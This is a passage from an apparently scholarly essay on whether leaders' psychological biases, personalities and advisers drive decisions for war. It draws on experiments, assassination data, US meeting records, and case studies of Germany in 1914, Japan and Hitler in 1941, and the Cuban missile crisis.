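Most experiments on foreign policy use students or members of the public, because leaders are busy and wary of being studied. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund argue in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (2021) that these samples can mislead, because elites have more practice at making decisions, need the support of the groups that keep them in power, and may be less loss averse. Researchers often ask citizens to imagine that they are the president, but Dietrich and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which this made hawkish participants more hawkish and dovish participants more dovish.

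In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public. The two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. He also found that many of the gaps in their political attitudes come from differences in traits such as education, age or sex, rather than from expertise in foreign affairs.

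The studies in this section are mostly consistent with Kertzer. Politicians and citizens reacted to wording in much the same way. Where elites differed, as in the ultimatum game, they were often further from the rational model. The disease problem does not measure loss aversion directly, so Dietrich and colleagues could still be right that elites have less of it. Experiments on the public therefore seem a reasonable guide to whether officials have a bias, but a poorer guide to its size. None of these comparisons shows how officials behave at work, among colleagues and staff.

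### Do groups correct their members?

Defenders of rational models have long replied to psychologists that leaders decide in groups. Discussion can reduce random mistakes. If five advisers each misjudge the chance of victory by about 20 percentage points, some too high and others too low, their average is typically off by only about nine. But an error that all five share remains in the average.

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments to test whether groups correct three biases their members share: the tendencies to discount an offer because an adversary made it, to see harm as intended, and to take risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals on all three. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly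 more likely to end in disagreement.

Diversity helps a group when its members make different mistakes, but most people seem to share these biases. However, the participants were members of the public, and a short discussion between strangers lacks much of what a government relies on, such as specialist staff, written assessments and ministries with opposing interests. The experiments are strong evidence that discussion alone does not cure bias, but they are less informative about a process in which someone has the job of finding evidence against the favoured plan.

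### From a survey answer to a decision for war

Friedman accepts that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and says that his results measure their intuition. He gives two reasons why intuition still matters. First impressions act as an anchor, so later analysis tends to correct them too little. Officials often have to decide quickly, and even when they have time, the most senior ones rarely use the formal methods that ordinary intelligence analysts use.

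The Canadian forecasts show that professionals can avoid overconfidence in their daily work. But analysts do not decide whether to go to war, and a careful forecast helps only if the leader reads and believes it. The most important unknown is therefore how much staff work reduces a leader's error. If staff work halved the 0.33 error from the bargaining example, a settlement would again be possible, unless the other leader made a similar error.

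None of these studies tested a representative group of presidents and prime ministers, who are usually out of researchers' reach. Dietrich and colleagues consider advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior officers useful substitutes in most cases. They may be, but top leaders have gone through a long selection process, and nobody has tested whether it favours people whose confidence matches their accuracy or people who are merely confident.

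Governments could answer part of this question themselves by recording the probabilities that officials and advisers state before major decisions and checking them later against what happened, but few do. US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted keeping systematic scores, partly for fear of exposing analysts to too much criticism. Every class Friedman surveyed told him they had not received this kind of feedback before.

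## Does it matter who the leader is?

Realists such as Mearsheimer expect the balance of power to shape a state's policy far more than the character of its leaders. If they are right, replacing a leader should change little. Comparing how often different kinds of leader go to war is an unreliable test of this, because countries often choose leaders to suit the circumstances. Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, when Britain was already at war, so his leading a country at war is not evidence that he made war more likely.

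Suppose hawks and doves would make the same decisions in office. Any leader has a 30 per cent chance of going to war in dangerous times and a 5 per cent chance in calm times. Voters choose a hawk in 80 per cent of elections held in dangerous times and 20 per cent of those held in calm times. If dangerous and calm times are equally common, 25 per cent of hawks will go to war, compared with 10 per cent of doves. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that hawks cause wars, although the choice of leader made no difference.

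### Assassinations that succeed and fail

To avoid this problem, researchers need cases in which chance decides whether a leader stays in power. On 8 November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. He survived by luck, because he had finished his speech earlier than planned.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, relies on the luck involved in whether an assassination attempt succeeds. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded, and compared what happened after successes and failures. Unstable countries may see more attempts, but that affects both groups because every case involved an attempt.

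Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt on an autocrat failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions, perhaps because democratic institutions already limited what any one leader could do. Killing a leader tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, but some evidence suggests that it ended large ones sooner.

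These results are hard to explain if leaders are interchangeable. However, a failed assassination attempt can also change a country, for example if the autocrat survives and cracks down. A successful one can start a struggle over the succession, which might worsen a small conflict whatever the dead leader was like. The study is therefore stronger evidence that suddenly losing a leader matters than that the leader's character matters.

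### Life before office

In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis used data on the lives of more than 2,000 leaders since 1875 to look for the traits that matter. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. One possible explanation is that military service makes people more comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches them the harm it does.

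A leader's early life comes before any dispute they start in office, so the dispute can't have caused it. But the selection problem remains, because a country that has just had a civil war is more likely to have a former rebel as its leader and may also have more quarrels with its neighbours.

### A wide face and a weak correlation

A trait can be linked to war even when it is almost useless for predicting what a particular leader will do. In *Looks that kill*, Miller (2026) studied the faces of more than 1,700 leaders from 174 countries who held office between 1947 and 2010. The study measured the ratio of each face's width at the cheekbones to its height from the upper lip to the brow, which some evolutionary psychologists treat as a sign of aggression. Leaders with a higher ratio were more likely to start conflicts, especially early in their time in office.

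*臉部寬窄決定好戰程度* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, gives the sample as 1,761 leaders and says that wide-faced leaders were at least three times as likely as narrow-faced ones to start a militarised dispute in their first year. The size of this effect depends on how common such disputes are. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent for narrow-faced leaders and 3 per cent for an equal number of wide-faced ones. Then 97 per cent of wide-faced leaders would start no dispute that year. The correlation between face width and starting a dispute would be only about 0.07, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means face width predicts disputes perfectly. Squaring the correlation shows that face width would account for about half of one per cent of the variation.

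Even this weak link may not come from personality. As 林 notes, countries under threat may prefer leaders who look tough. Americans elected Ronald Reagan in 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis and less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller's result holds when he controls for lasting differences between countries, but that does not rule out a country choosing a tough-looking leader because its situation has just worsened. The link fades the longer leaders stay in office. Miller attributes this to new leaders fighting to establish a reputation while their rivals still know little about them, but the link would also fade if the threat that brought them to power passed.

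Psychologists disagree about whether the ratio of a person's face width to its height is related to their behaviour. *Men's Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Aggression* (Haselhuhn, Ormiston and Wong, 2015) combined earlier studies and found a small link between the ratio and aggression in men. But *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch*, which surveyed more than 1,000 business executives and people who knew them well, found very little evidence that the ratio predicts antisocial tendencies. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of a leader's aggression, even if its correlation with conflict is real.

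### Hawks in the room

American records allow a better test, because the same president meets different advisers at different times. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988.

The researchers estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was using a survey in which American foreign policy elites had answered fifteen questions on subjects such as using force to contain communism. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from party, education, military service and other traits, then used it to score the participants from their biographies. The scores are rough, because two people with the same traits get the same score even if one is a hawk and the other a dove.

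Measures of hawkishness match what people said in the meetings. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. Presidents seem to have wanted advice, since they asked others for information or ideas in about a third of their contributions. In a sample of the meetings, 64 per cent included some disagreement.

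The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, meaning anything from a verbal threat to the use of force. Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the most dovish group of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. An increase of 0.1 in average hawkishness, on a scale from 0 to 1, would raise the expected number by about 35 per cent.

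The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference to the expected number of conflictual decisions, which was 0.26 under the most dovish president and 0.28 under the most hawkish. Jost and colleagues also found little sign of an effect when they applied the approach of Horowitz, Stam and Ellis to US presidents. But the meetings they studied cover only eight presidents, so one unusual president could distort the result. Adversaries may also be more careful around hawkish presidents, which would give those presidents fewer reasons to use force.

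Hawkish advisers might also be a result of the president's decision to fight rather than a cause of it. A president who has already decided to fight can exclude doves from meetings, as Lyndon Johnson did in 1965 when he kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. To reduce this problem, Jost and colleagues compared meetings under the same president and accounted for what was on the agenda. They also looked at the whole period month by month, regardless of meetings, and found that the United States got into more militarised disputes when its most senior advisers were more hawkish.

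Advisers' hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents did not simply appoint people like themselves either. These checks make it likely that advisers have some influence of their own, but they can't fully rule out that a president who expects trouble appoints a hawkish defence secretary to deal with it.

Discussion did not correct shared biases in the group experiments described earlier. The meeting records suggest that a group's decision also depends on who is in it. This is harder to explain if a state's choices are predicted from its power and alliances alone. It fits more easily with Mearsheimer and Rosato's argument, since two advisers may both have credible theories and still recommend opposite policies.

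### Leaders whom nobody can remove

Some dictators have to answer to party officials or generals who could remove them. In a personalist regime, the leader controls the army, the security services and appointments so completely that nobody can remove him. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. Overall, civilian regimes with powerful elites started conflicts no more often than democracies, while personalist regimes and military juntas started them more often. Weeks argued that personalist dictators have little reason to fear punishment for a failed war, and that the people who win this kind of power tend to be unusually willing to use force.

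McDermott adds a psychological explanation, arguing that leaders with few checks on them act more on their biases. She discusses four biases, starting with overconfidence and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take and how much they will cost. The third, the illusion of validity, is trusting a prediction too much because it fits a coherent story. For example, in a study by Scott Plous, people thought a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, even though the second possibility includes the first. The fourth is the prominence effect, in which people who have to justify a choice let one value, such as national security, outweigh everything else.

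McDermott thinks leaders who don't have to persuade a broad coalition have less reason to reflect before acting. They also tend to choose advisers for loyalty over competence. She cites Stephen Rosen's argument that tyrants learn to trust their instincts because boldness helped them win power.

Experiments support the existence of these biases, although few of the participants were political leaders. In one war game that McDermott cites, overconfident players were more likely to attack. Weeks's comparison is evidence that personalist regimes start more conflicts. But McDermott only infers that bias explains the difference, and she offers no data comparing the judgement of leaders who face checks with that of leaders who don't.

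Jackson and Morelli's model offers another explanation, in which a dictator who keeps the gains from victory and bears few of the losses from defeat will start more wars, even with perfect judgement. Institutional checks don't guarantee that a leader listens. McDermott describes how President Carter grew frustrated with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who opposed the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance couldn't attend.

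Private prewar forecasts would again help tell these explanations apart. McDermott's explanation would gain support if personal dictators misjudged the likely cost or length of their wars more often than other leaders.

### Can different leaders be equally rational?

Personality can change a decision without making it irrational, as in the earlier example of a leader who craves glory. McDermott thinks the threat of nuclear retaliation probably would not deter a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness, and she counts this against the assumption that leaders are rational. But a leader who doesn't care whether anyone else survives could attack without making any error of reasoning. Such indifference is monstrous, but a model of deterrence that included it would still predict the attack.

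Leaders with the same goals can also hold different beliefs. Jost and colleagues note that hawks and doves disagree about what adversaries want and how well force works. In the earlier example of the disputed province, a hawk who put the chance of victory at 70 per cent should fight, while a dove who put it at 50 per cent should settle.

If two leaders see the same intelligence and reach different estimates, at least one estimate must be inaccurate, but both may be reasonable when the evidence is thin.

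Leaders who behave alike, on the other hand, could all share the same bias. Suppose every leader overestimated the chance of victory by ten percentage points. An assassination would then replace one overconfident leader with another, and Jones and Olken's comparison would not reveal the bias. Finding that a change of leader had no effect on war would therefore not show that leaders are rational. To find a bias that all leaders share, researchers have to compare leaders' beliefs with the facts.

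## What do the decisions of 1914 and 1941 show?

Good private records of leaders' reasoning survive from Germany in July 1914, from Japan in 1941, and from the German army command as it planned the attack on the Soviet Union.

### Germany's calculated risk

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's closest ally. A week later, the German emperor Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did to Serbia. Russia protected Serbia, and France was allied to Russia, so the promise risked war across Europe.

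In *The Illusion of Limited War*, first published in 1969, Jarausch (2012) explains the promise largely from the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's personal assistant. The German foreign office had just received two army studies of Russia's growing power and its railway building. Bethmann told Riezler that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia finished its railways in Poland. He also feared that Austria would turn to the Western powers if Germany held it back. According to Riezler's entry for 8 July, Bethmann thought an attack on Serbia "can lead to world war", but he believed that doing nothing would be worse.

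Jarausch describes three outcomes that Bethmann had in mind. In the best, Austria would quickly defeat Serbia and the Entente (Russia, France and Britain) would split. The second was a continental war against Russia and France, which the generals thought Germany had a good chance of winning. The third, a world war that included Britain, was unacceptable.

Suppose Bethmann valued a local war at 60, a continental war at 0 and a world war at −200, and valued the slow decline he expected from holding Austria back at −40. If Britain stayed out, he thought a local war and a continental war equally likely. Backing Austria then had a higher expected utility than holding it back as long as the chance of a world war was below about 30 per cent. If he exaggerated the threat from Russia, and the decline would really have been worth only −10, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. The decision therefore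 depended mainly on his beliefs about Russia's future and Britain's neutrality.

### Was it a preventive war?

In the rational reading, Germany was a declining state that preferred to fight before Russia grew stronger. Bethmann told a liberal politician in February 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and he cited the generals' claim that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged a preventive war in the spring of 1914.

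Historians still dispute whether Germany's fear of Russia was reasonable. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Stephen Schuker argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its forces. Jervis replies that their fears do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations. Fearon's model partly supports Jervis, because a rising state can demand more even if it never plans to attack. But if Schuker is right, Germany had less to lose by waiting, so a smaller risk was worth taking.

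Dale Copeland goes further than Jarausch and argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, because this might be its last good chance to fight. But Germany's leaders did not share a single ranking of outcomes. Copeland's argument describes Moltke better than Bethmann, who hoped that the Tsar would be unwilling to fight or that France would urge peace.

Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) raised a harder problem for the view that leaders decided rationally. All the great powers on the continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. But if Germany's chance of beating Russia was about to fall from 60 to 40 per cent, Russia's was about to rise from 40 to 60, so Russia should have wanted to wait. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, Snyder's answer is that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each power's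 calculations.

According to Riezler's diary, Bethmann thought Germany had a chance of winning if war came from the east, because it would then be fighting for Austria. He could count on the Austrian army in a war over Serbia, but he thought Austria might be unable or unwilling to fight in a later war over some German interest. Two rivals can both prefer to fight early if each expects its own ally to be less reliable later. Such worries can be rational, but historians can find them in almost any crisis.

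Jack Levy disputed Snyder's argument in *Correspondence* (Snyder and Levy, 2015). Copeland's reading also suggests that the powers were less alike than Snyder's puzzle implies. Copeland thinks France and Russia would have preferred the status quo, and mobilised only because they expected war within days.

In an earlier study based on rational choice theory, Levy concluded that war was already highly probable by the time of the assassination. The alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems left the leaders only a few options, and fewer as the crisis went on. If he is right, replacing Bethmann with a calmer chancellor would have lowered the chance of war only a little.

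### Hopes of Britain and of a short war

The psychological explanation focuses on what Bethmann expected Britain to do. On 4 June 1914, he told the Bavarian ambassador that Britain would join Germany's enemies if war came. In early July he still thought his ambassador in London trusted the British too much. But on 23 July he assured Wilhelm that Britain was unlikely to enter the war immediately. He had become more hopeful just when his policy needed British neutrality, as one would expect from wishful thinking.

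The two statements are not quite contradictory, because Britain might have joined a war late. Bethmann also had a reason to sound hopeful on 23 July. He wanted Wilhelm to continue his cruise off Norway, since an early return might alarm the British navy. The change in tone is therefore only moderate evidence of bias.

Bethmann's reaction to bad news is more informative. On 27 July, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, made clear that he could no longer stay out of the quarrel. Over the next three days, Bethmann pressed Austria increasingly hard to stop at Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and negotiate. He also offered to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral, an offer a British official called "astounding". Bethmann changed course when the estimate that mattered most to him, the chance of British neutrality, changed. That supports the rational reading, although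 he still overestimated his chances of making a deal with Britain.

By then Bethmann had little time. On 30 July he told Prussian ministers that "we have lost control", and the next morning Russia's general mobilisation was confirmed in Berlin. He had said a week earlier that if Russia mobilised, Germany would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. His policy resembled Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", except that Austria and Russia each controlled part of the risk. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that the generals simply overwhelmed the politicians. He points out that states had little reason to compromise until war was close, so negotiations began late.

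Leaders also misjudged what the war would be like. In *The Cult of the Offensive and International Relations Theory*, Van Evera (1984) describes how machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. Bethmann expected a "brief storm". Believing that attackers will win quickly makes war look less destructive and a first strike more valuable, and both effects shrink the bargaining range.

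The records do not support the form of optimism that Kingston (2014) describes in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, in which European leaders had deluded themselves that war could never happen. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, finds that decision-makers in every capital recognised the hazards, and Riezler's diary supports this for Bethmann. Kingston also mentions Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), whose title suggests people who did not see where they were going, but the book is more useful for showing that Austria had serious grievances against Serbia. Trachtenberg can therefore argue that Russia and France challenged a vital Austrian interest by protecting Serbia.

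### The Kaiser's moods

Kaiser Wilhelm's behaviour seems the easiest to explain psychologically. After the assassination he wrote that the reckoning with Serbia must come "now or never". *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914* reproduces the notes he wrote on telegrams from Vienna. Next to a report that the plotters had chosen very young assassins because the law would spare them the heaviest penalties, he wrote that he hoped this was not so. On 28 July he suddenly decided that Austria should be content with a diplomatic victory. Two days later he wrote that Britain, France and Russia had arranged the war to destroy Germany.

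Wilhelm reversed his position on 28 July after reading Serbia's conciliatory reply to Austria's demands, which was important new evidence that a rational leader would have taken into account. *The First World War* describes how awkward this was for the chancellor, Bethmann, and the foreign ministry, who had built their policy on Wilhelm's earlier support for Austria. Bethmann passed on the British offer of mediation without endorsing it. On that day the most emotional man in the German leadership judged the evidence better than his ministers did. In the note about a plot, by contrast, Wilhelm explained his enemies' behaviour entirely by their hostility and ignored how they were reacting to Germany.

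Riezler's diary is the most useful document for deciding which reading is right, because it shows that Bethmann saw the risk of a world war and accepted it out of fear of Russia. But it does not show how likely he thought Britain was to enter the war, and historians have questioned whether Riezler later rewrote the entries for July 1914. The ambassador's report of 4 June is more reliable, since nobody then knew that a crisis was coming. It confirms that Bethmann already feared Russia, but also that he rejected a preventive strike, which he thought would bring down several monarchies. He changed his mind about the risk only after Sarajevo.

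### Japan counts its oil

In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets and stopped selling it oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that the reserves would last two years, or a year and a half in wartime. He had already warned his colleagues that Japan's chances against the United States would shrink over time, because the Americans were building a much larger fleet.

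Japan's leaders knew how strong the United States was. According to Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), the introduction to a talk by the historian Eri Hotta, it had ten times Japan's industrial base and a homeland that Japan could not attack. In August 1941, a government institute simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. In private, Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation. At a meeting of government and military leaders on 1 November, he would vouch only for the first two years of fighting. On 5 November, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told a conference before the emperor that Japan would become a third-class nation if it waited.

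According to HistoryNet, Japan had to choose in 1941 between economic ruin, accepting an American demand to leave China, and war with a far stronger enemy. It quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who concluded that "the Japanese decision for war appears to have been rational". Sagan means that Japan's leaders consciously calculated how best to serve consistent goals.

Suppose Japan's leaders valued giving in at −60, and war offered a 15 per cent chance of a negotiated peace in which they lost nothing and an 85 per cent chance of defeat. If they valued defeat at −65, war had an expected utility of about −55 and was the better choice, even though Japan would probably lose. For someone who weighs losses in proportion to their size, war is better unless defeat is worse than about −71.

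Prospect theory lowers that limit. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people treat an 85 per cent chance of a loss roughly as if it were 72 per cent, but give a certain loss its full weight. Combined with the value function described earlier, this implies that someone would fight unless defeat were worse than about −87. The two theories therefore predict different choices only if Japan's leaders valued defeat between −71 and −87. Nobody recorded that value, so we can't tell from the decision to gamble alone whether loss aversion caused it.

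Tojo's remarks about China are better evidence of bias. In October 1941 he opposed withdrawing troops from China partly because hundreds of thousands of Japanese soldiers had already been killed or wounded there, which is the kind of reasoning the sunk-cost explanation predicts. He also gave a reason about the future, arguing that withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. By then Japan had come to see its recent conquests as its own, so leaving China felt like a loss.

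### How would the war end?

Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, finds that Japan overestimated its military prowess and underestimated the resolve of an aroused American society. The 15 per cent chance in the example depends on that judgement. Record also blames American leaders, who overestimated how well economic sanctions would deter Japan and overlooked the role of fear and honour in Japanese thinking.

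On 15 November 1941, Japan's leaders approved a plan for ending the war. They did not expect to conquer the United States, but hoped that Germany and Italy would help them force Britain to surrender and that Americans would then lose the will to fight. The plan helps Sagan's case because it at least described how war could lead to peace. But its most important step was outside Japan's control. On 5 December, two days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Soviet army began a counteroffensive near Moscow that made a quick German victory much less likely.

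The planners also expected to lose at most about a million tons of merchant shipping a year, but Japan lost nearly four million in 1944. One bad forecast does not prove a bias, but the navy had a reason to prefer a low figure. It wanted a decision before its oil ran out, and a higher figure would have undermined the case for war, because Japan needed those ships to carry oil from the lands it meant to seize.

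The Carnegie Council's introduction says that the alternatives may have been "real or imagined". At the November meeting, the foreign and finance ministers asked whether the United States would really attack if Japan simply endured the embargo. Japan could also have seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies without attacking American territory. Roosevelt would then have had to persuade Congress to fight for a European colony. The navy thought this too dangerous, because American forces in the Philippines could cut the route back to Japan. This was a reasonable objection, but the option deserved a close comparison with a war that the navy's own chief would not promise to win. Sagan's calculation shows that war could be the best of three options, but it does not show that Japan's leaders had looked hard enough for a fourth.

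### Hitler attacks the Soviet Union

On 31 July 1940, Hitler told his commanders that Britain was holding out because it hoped for Soviet and American help, and that Germany should destroy the Soviet Union to end that hope. Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, recorded the argument in his diary. A few days later, an army planner estimated that the campaign would take 9 to 17 weeks. Hitler expected the Soviet state to collapse after the first heavy defeats.

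Scholars who see the decision as rational, such as Mearsheimer and Rosato, take the argument about Britain at face value and explain Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union by strategy, not ideology. Roberts replies that Hitler's worldview led him to see war as the way to remove a Soviet threat, and that Nazi ideology made the invasion a war of extermination. Both explanations can be true, because a strategic aim can explain why Hitler wanted the Soviet Union out of the war, while ideology explains why he ruled out living beside it and why he thought Slavs would fight badly.

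German intelligence badly underestimated the Red Army. On 11 August 1941, seven weeks after the invasion began, Halder wrote that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already identified 360. But foreign governments made a similar mistake. The day after the invasion, the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told Roosevelt that his advisers expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union in one to three months. British planners also expected a quick Soviet collapse.

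Britain badly needed the Soviet Union to survive, so wishful thinking cannot explain its pessimism about Soviet chances. Both Britain and Germany had seen Stalin shoot many of his senior officers in the late 1930s and the Red Army struggle against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Jervis's explanation fits better, because observers interpreted secret and ambiguous evidence using what they already believed about the Soviet state. Some of those beliefs may have been prejudices that German and British officers shared, so their agreement does not show that the estimate was sound.

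A reasonable estimate can also support a reckless plan. Suppose Hitler gave a quick victory a 70 per cent chance and valued it at 100, valued a long war at −300, and valued staying at peace with the Soviet Union at 0. The expected utility of attacking is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = −20, which is worse than peace, so he should not attack. A mistaken estimate was much more dangerous for Hitler than for Stimson's advisers, yet his army went east without enough winter clothing for a long campaign.

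In 1937, the general Heinz Guderian published an estimate that the Soviets had 10,000 tanks, about half the true number. He later wrote that Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed that figure. If the story is true, better information could have prevented the war, but Hitler already had some of that information and dismissed it. However, the story comes from the memoirs of a general who had strong reason to blame Hitler. Halder's diary is stronger evidence because he wrote it at the time and recorded an error by his own staff.

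### Four days after Pearl Harbor

Hitler declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941. Germany's treaty with Japan did not require this, since Japan had attacked first, although Hitler had privately promised Japan his support. A few weeks earlier he had still been avoiding such a war. Jervis, introducing Trachtenberg's essay, notes that in the autumn of 1941 Germany, not the United States, tried to keep the peace between them.

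Hudson Institute's *Hitler's American Gamble Review* ranks Hitler's declaration of war on the United States as his worst strategic blunder, above even the invasion of the Soviet Union. The review covers *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021) by the historians Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman. According to Library Journal's *Hitler’s American Gamble*, they argue that the United States might not have entered the war against Germany right after Pearl Harbor if Hitler had waited. Roosevelt had asked Congress to declare war only on Japan. Publishers Weekly's *Hitler’s American Gamble* notes that the public was eager to fight Japan, but that Roosevelt would have struggled to bring the country into another war.

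But the same book also makes Hitler's decision easier to understand. American supplies were already keeping Britain in the war, and American warships were clashing with German submarines in the Atlantic. A review at HistoryNet concludes that the declaration was more rational than people often suppose. Suppose Hitler valued permanent peace with the United States at 100, and valued declaring war at 20 because it would let his submarines attack freely and keep Japan in the fight. He should then declare war if he thought there was less than a 20 per cent chance that the Americans would otherwise stay out.

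Hitler's private mood gives reason to doubt that he weighed the decision so coolly. Kirk Center's *Hitler’s American Gamble* describes him as elated by Japan's entry into the war. He said that Germany now had an ally that had never lost a war, and he believed angry Americans would concentrate on the Pacific. Japan's record of victories was a poor guide to a war with the world's largest economy. The British and Americans also misjudged Japan, but they underestimated it, partly out of racism. Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank two of Britain's best warships.

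The public document that bears most directly on Hitler's reasoning is a secret American war plan, which the *Chicago Tribune* published on 4 December. It called for a huge army to invade German-held Europe in 1943, and Hitler mentioned it in his speech declaring war. The plan supported his view that the Americans were coming anyway, and it suggested that he had more than a year to defeat the Soviet Union first. But it also showed that American planners meant to put Germany first, which contradicted his hope that they would concentrate on the Pacific. He may have thought that Pearl Harbor had overturned the plan, but in that case he would have lost little by waiting a few weeks to find out.

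### Judging leaders by famous disasters

Everyone who studies these decisions knows how they ended. Jervis observes that historians do not agonise over who was responsible for the Franco-Prussian War, partly because Prussia won quickly, and that the debate about 1914 would be very different if the First World War had been short. He also warns that critics can blame a government for a disastrous war whatever it expected, either for misjudging the odds if it thought it would win easily or for knowingly walking into a catastrophe if it was pessimistic.

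The choice of cases adds another distortion. Suppose governments take 100 similar gambles, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail, and historians write about 36 of the failures but only 6 of the successes. Failures will then make up 86 per cent of the cases studied, so readers will overestimate how often such gambles fail, even if every account is accurate.

One remedy is to compare a disaster with similar decisions by the same leaders. Bethmann said that Germany had followed a "policy of utmost risk" in earlier crises over Morocco and Bosnia, with the risk growing each time. None of those crises led to a general war. During the Balkan wars of 1912–13 he urged Austria to be moderate, so his personality alone can't explain why he did the opposite in 1914. One reason for the change, according to Riezler's diary, was that Bethmann thought his position was worse than in 1912 because Austria was now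 on the defensive and harder to restrain.

Leaders also learn from an unrepresentative set of cases. In 1940, Hitler attacked France against the advice of several of his generals and won in six weeks. Observers who had judged the plan reckless may have been right about the odds, but the victory made them look timid. When he proposed attacking the Soviet Union, few of the generals who had doubted him about France objected.

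## What does the Cuban missile crisis show?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that neither wanted, and then reached a settlement. Rationalists cite the crisis as evidence that leaders show restraint when the consequences of war would be severe enough. Psychologists answer that both leaders blundered into danger and escaped partly through luck. The crisis is unusually well documented because President Kennedy secretly taped many meetings with his advisers, and Soviet officials took notes in the Presidium, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body.

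### Khrushchev's gamble

In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed stationing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Notes of the meeting in the Wilson Center Digital Archive record his plan: "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it." He wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba, and he thought the United States should put up with missiles nearby, as the Soviet Union did with American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Drawing on newly released Soviet documents, the historians Radchenko and Zubok (2023) add in *Blundering on the brink* that Khrushchev feared China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge his leadership of world communism.

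A rational leader could have had all these goals. The plan's weakness was Khrushchev's belief that the missiles would stay secret until they were in place. Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would hide them. In July the officer in charge of the missiles, Igor Statsenko, flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart. His team reported the problem, but Radchenko and Zubok think the report never reached Khrushchev. The Soviet commander in Cuba twice asked Moscow for better sites, and the general staff refused. Earlier, when a military adviser began to warn Khrushchev about American spy planes, the defence minister kicked the adviser under the table.

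Suppose Khrushchev valued success at 100, early discovery at −100 and sending no missiles at 0. If he thought secrecy was 80 per cent likely, the plan had an expected utility of 60. At 20 per cent, it was −60, so if he had known what Statsenko knew, he should have dropped the plan even with the same goals. The Presidium took two meetings over four days to approve it, so Khrushchev probably met some resistance. But officers could not correct a basic factual error, so the process fell well short of the "uninhibited" debate that Mearsheimer and Rosato require.

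American officials also misjudged Soviet plans. The CIA noticed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba in late August but took them for ordinary defences. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Kennedy's intelligence advisers doubted that the Soviets would install offensive missiles before those defences were ready. On 14 October his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, denied on television that Cuba had any offensive missiles, as an American U-2 spy plane was photographing them. As Jervis would expect, the officials had fitted ambiguous evidence to their theory of what the Soviets would do.

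### From an air strike to a blockade

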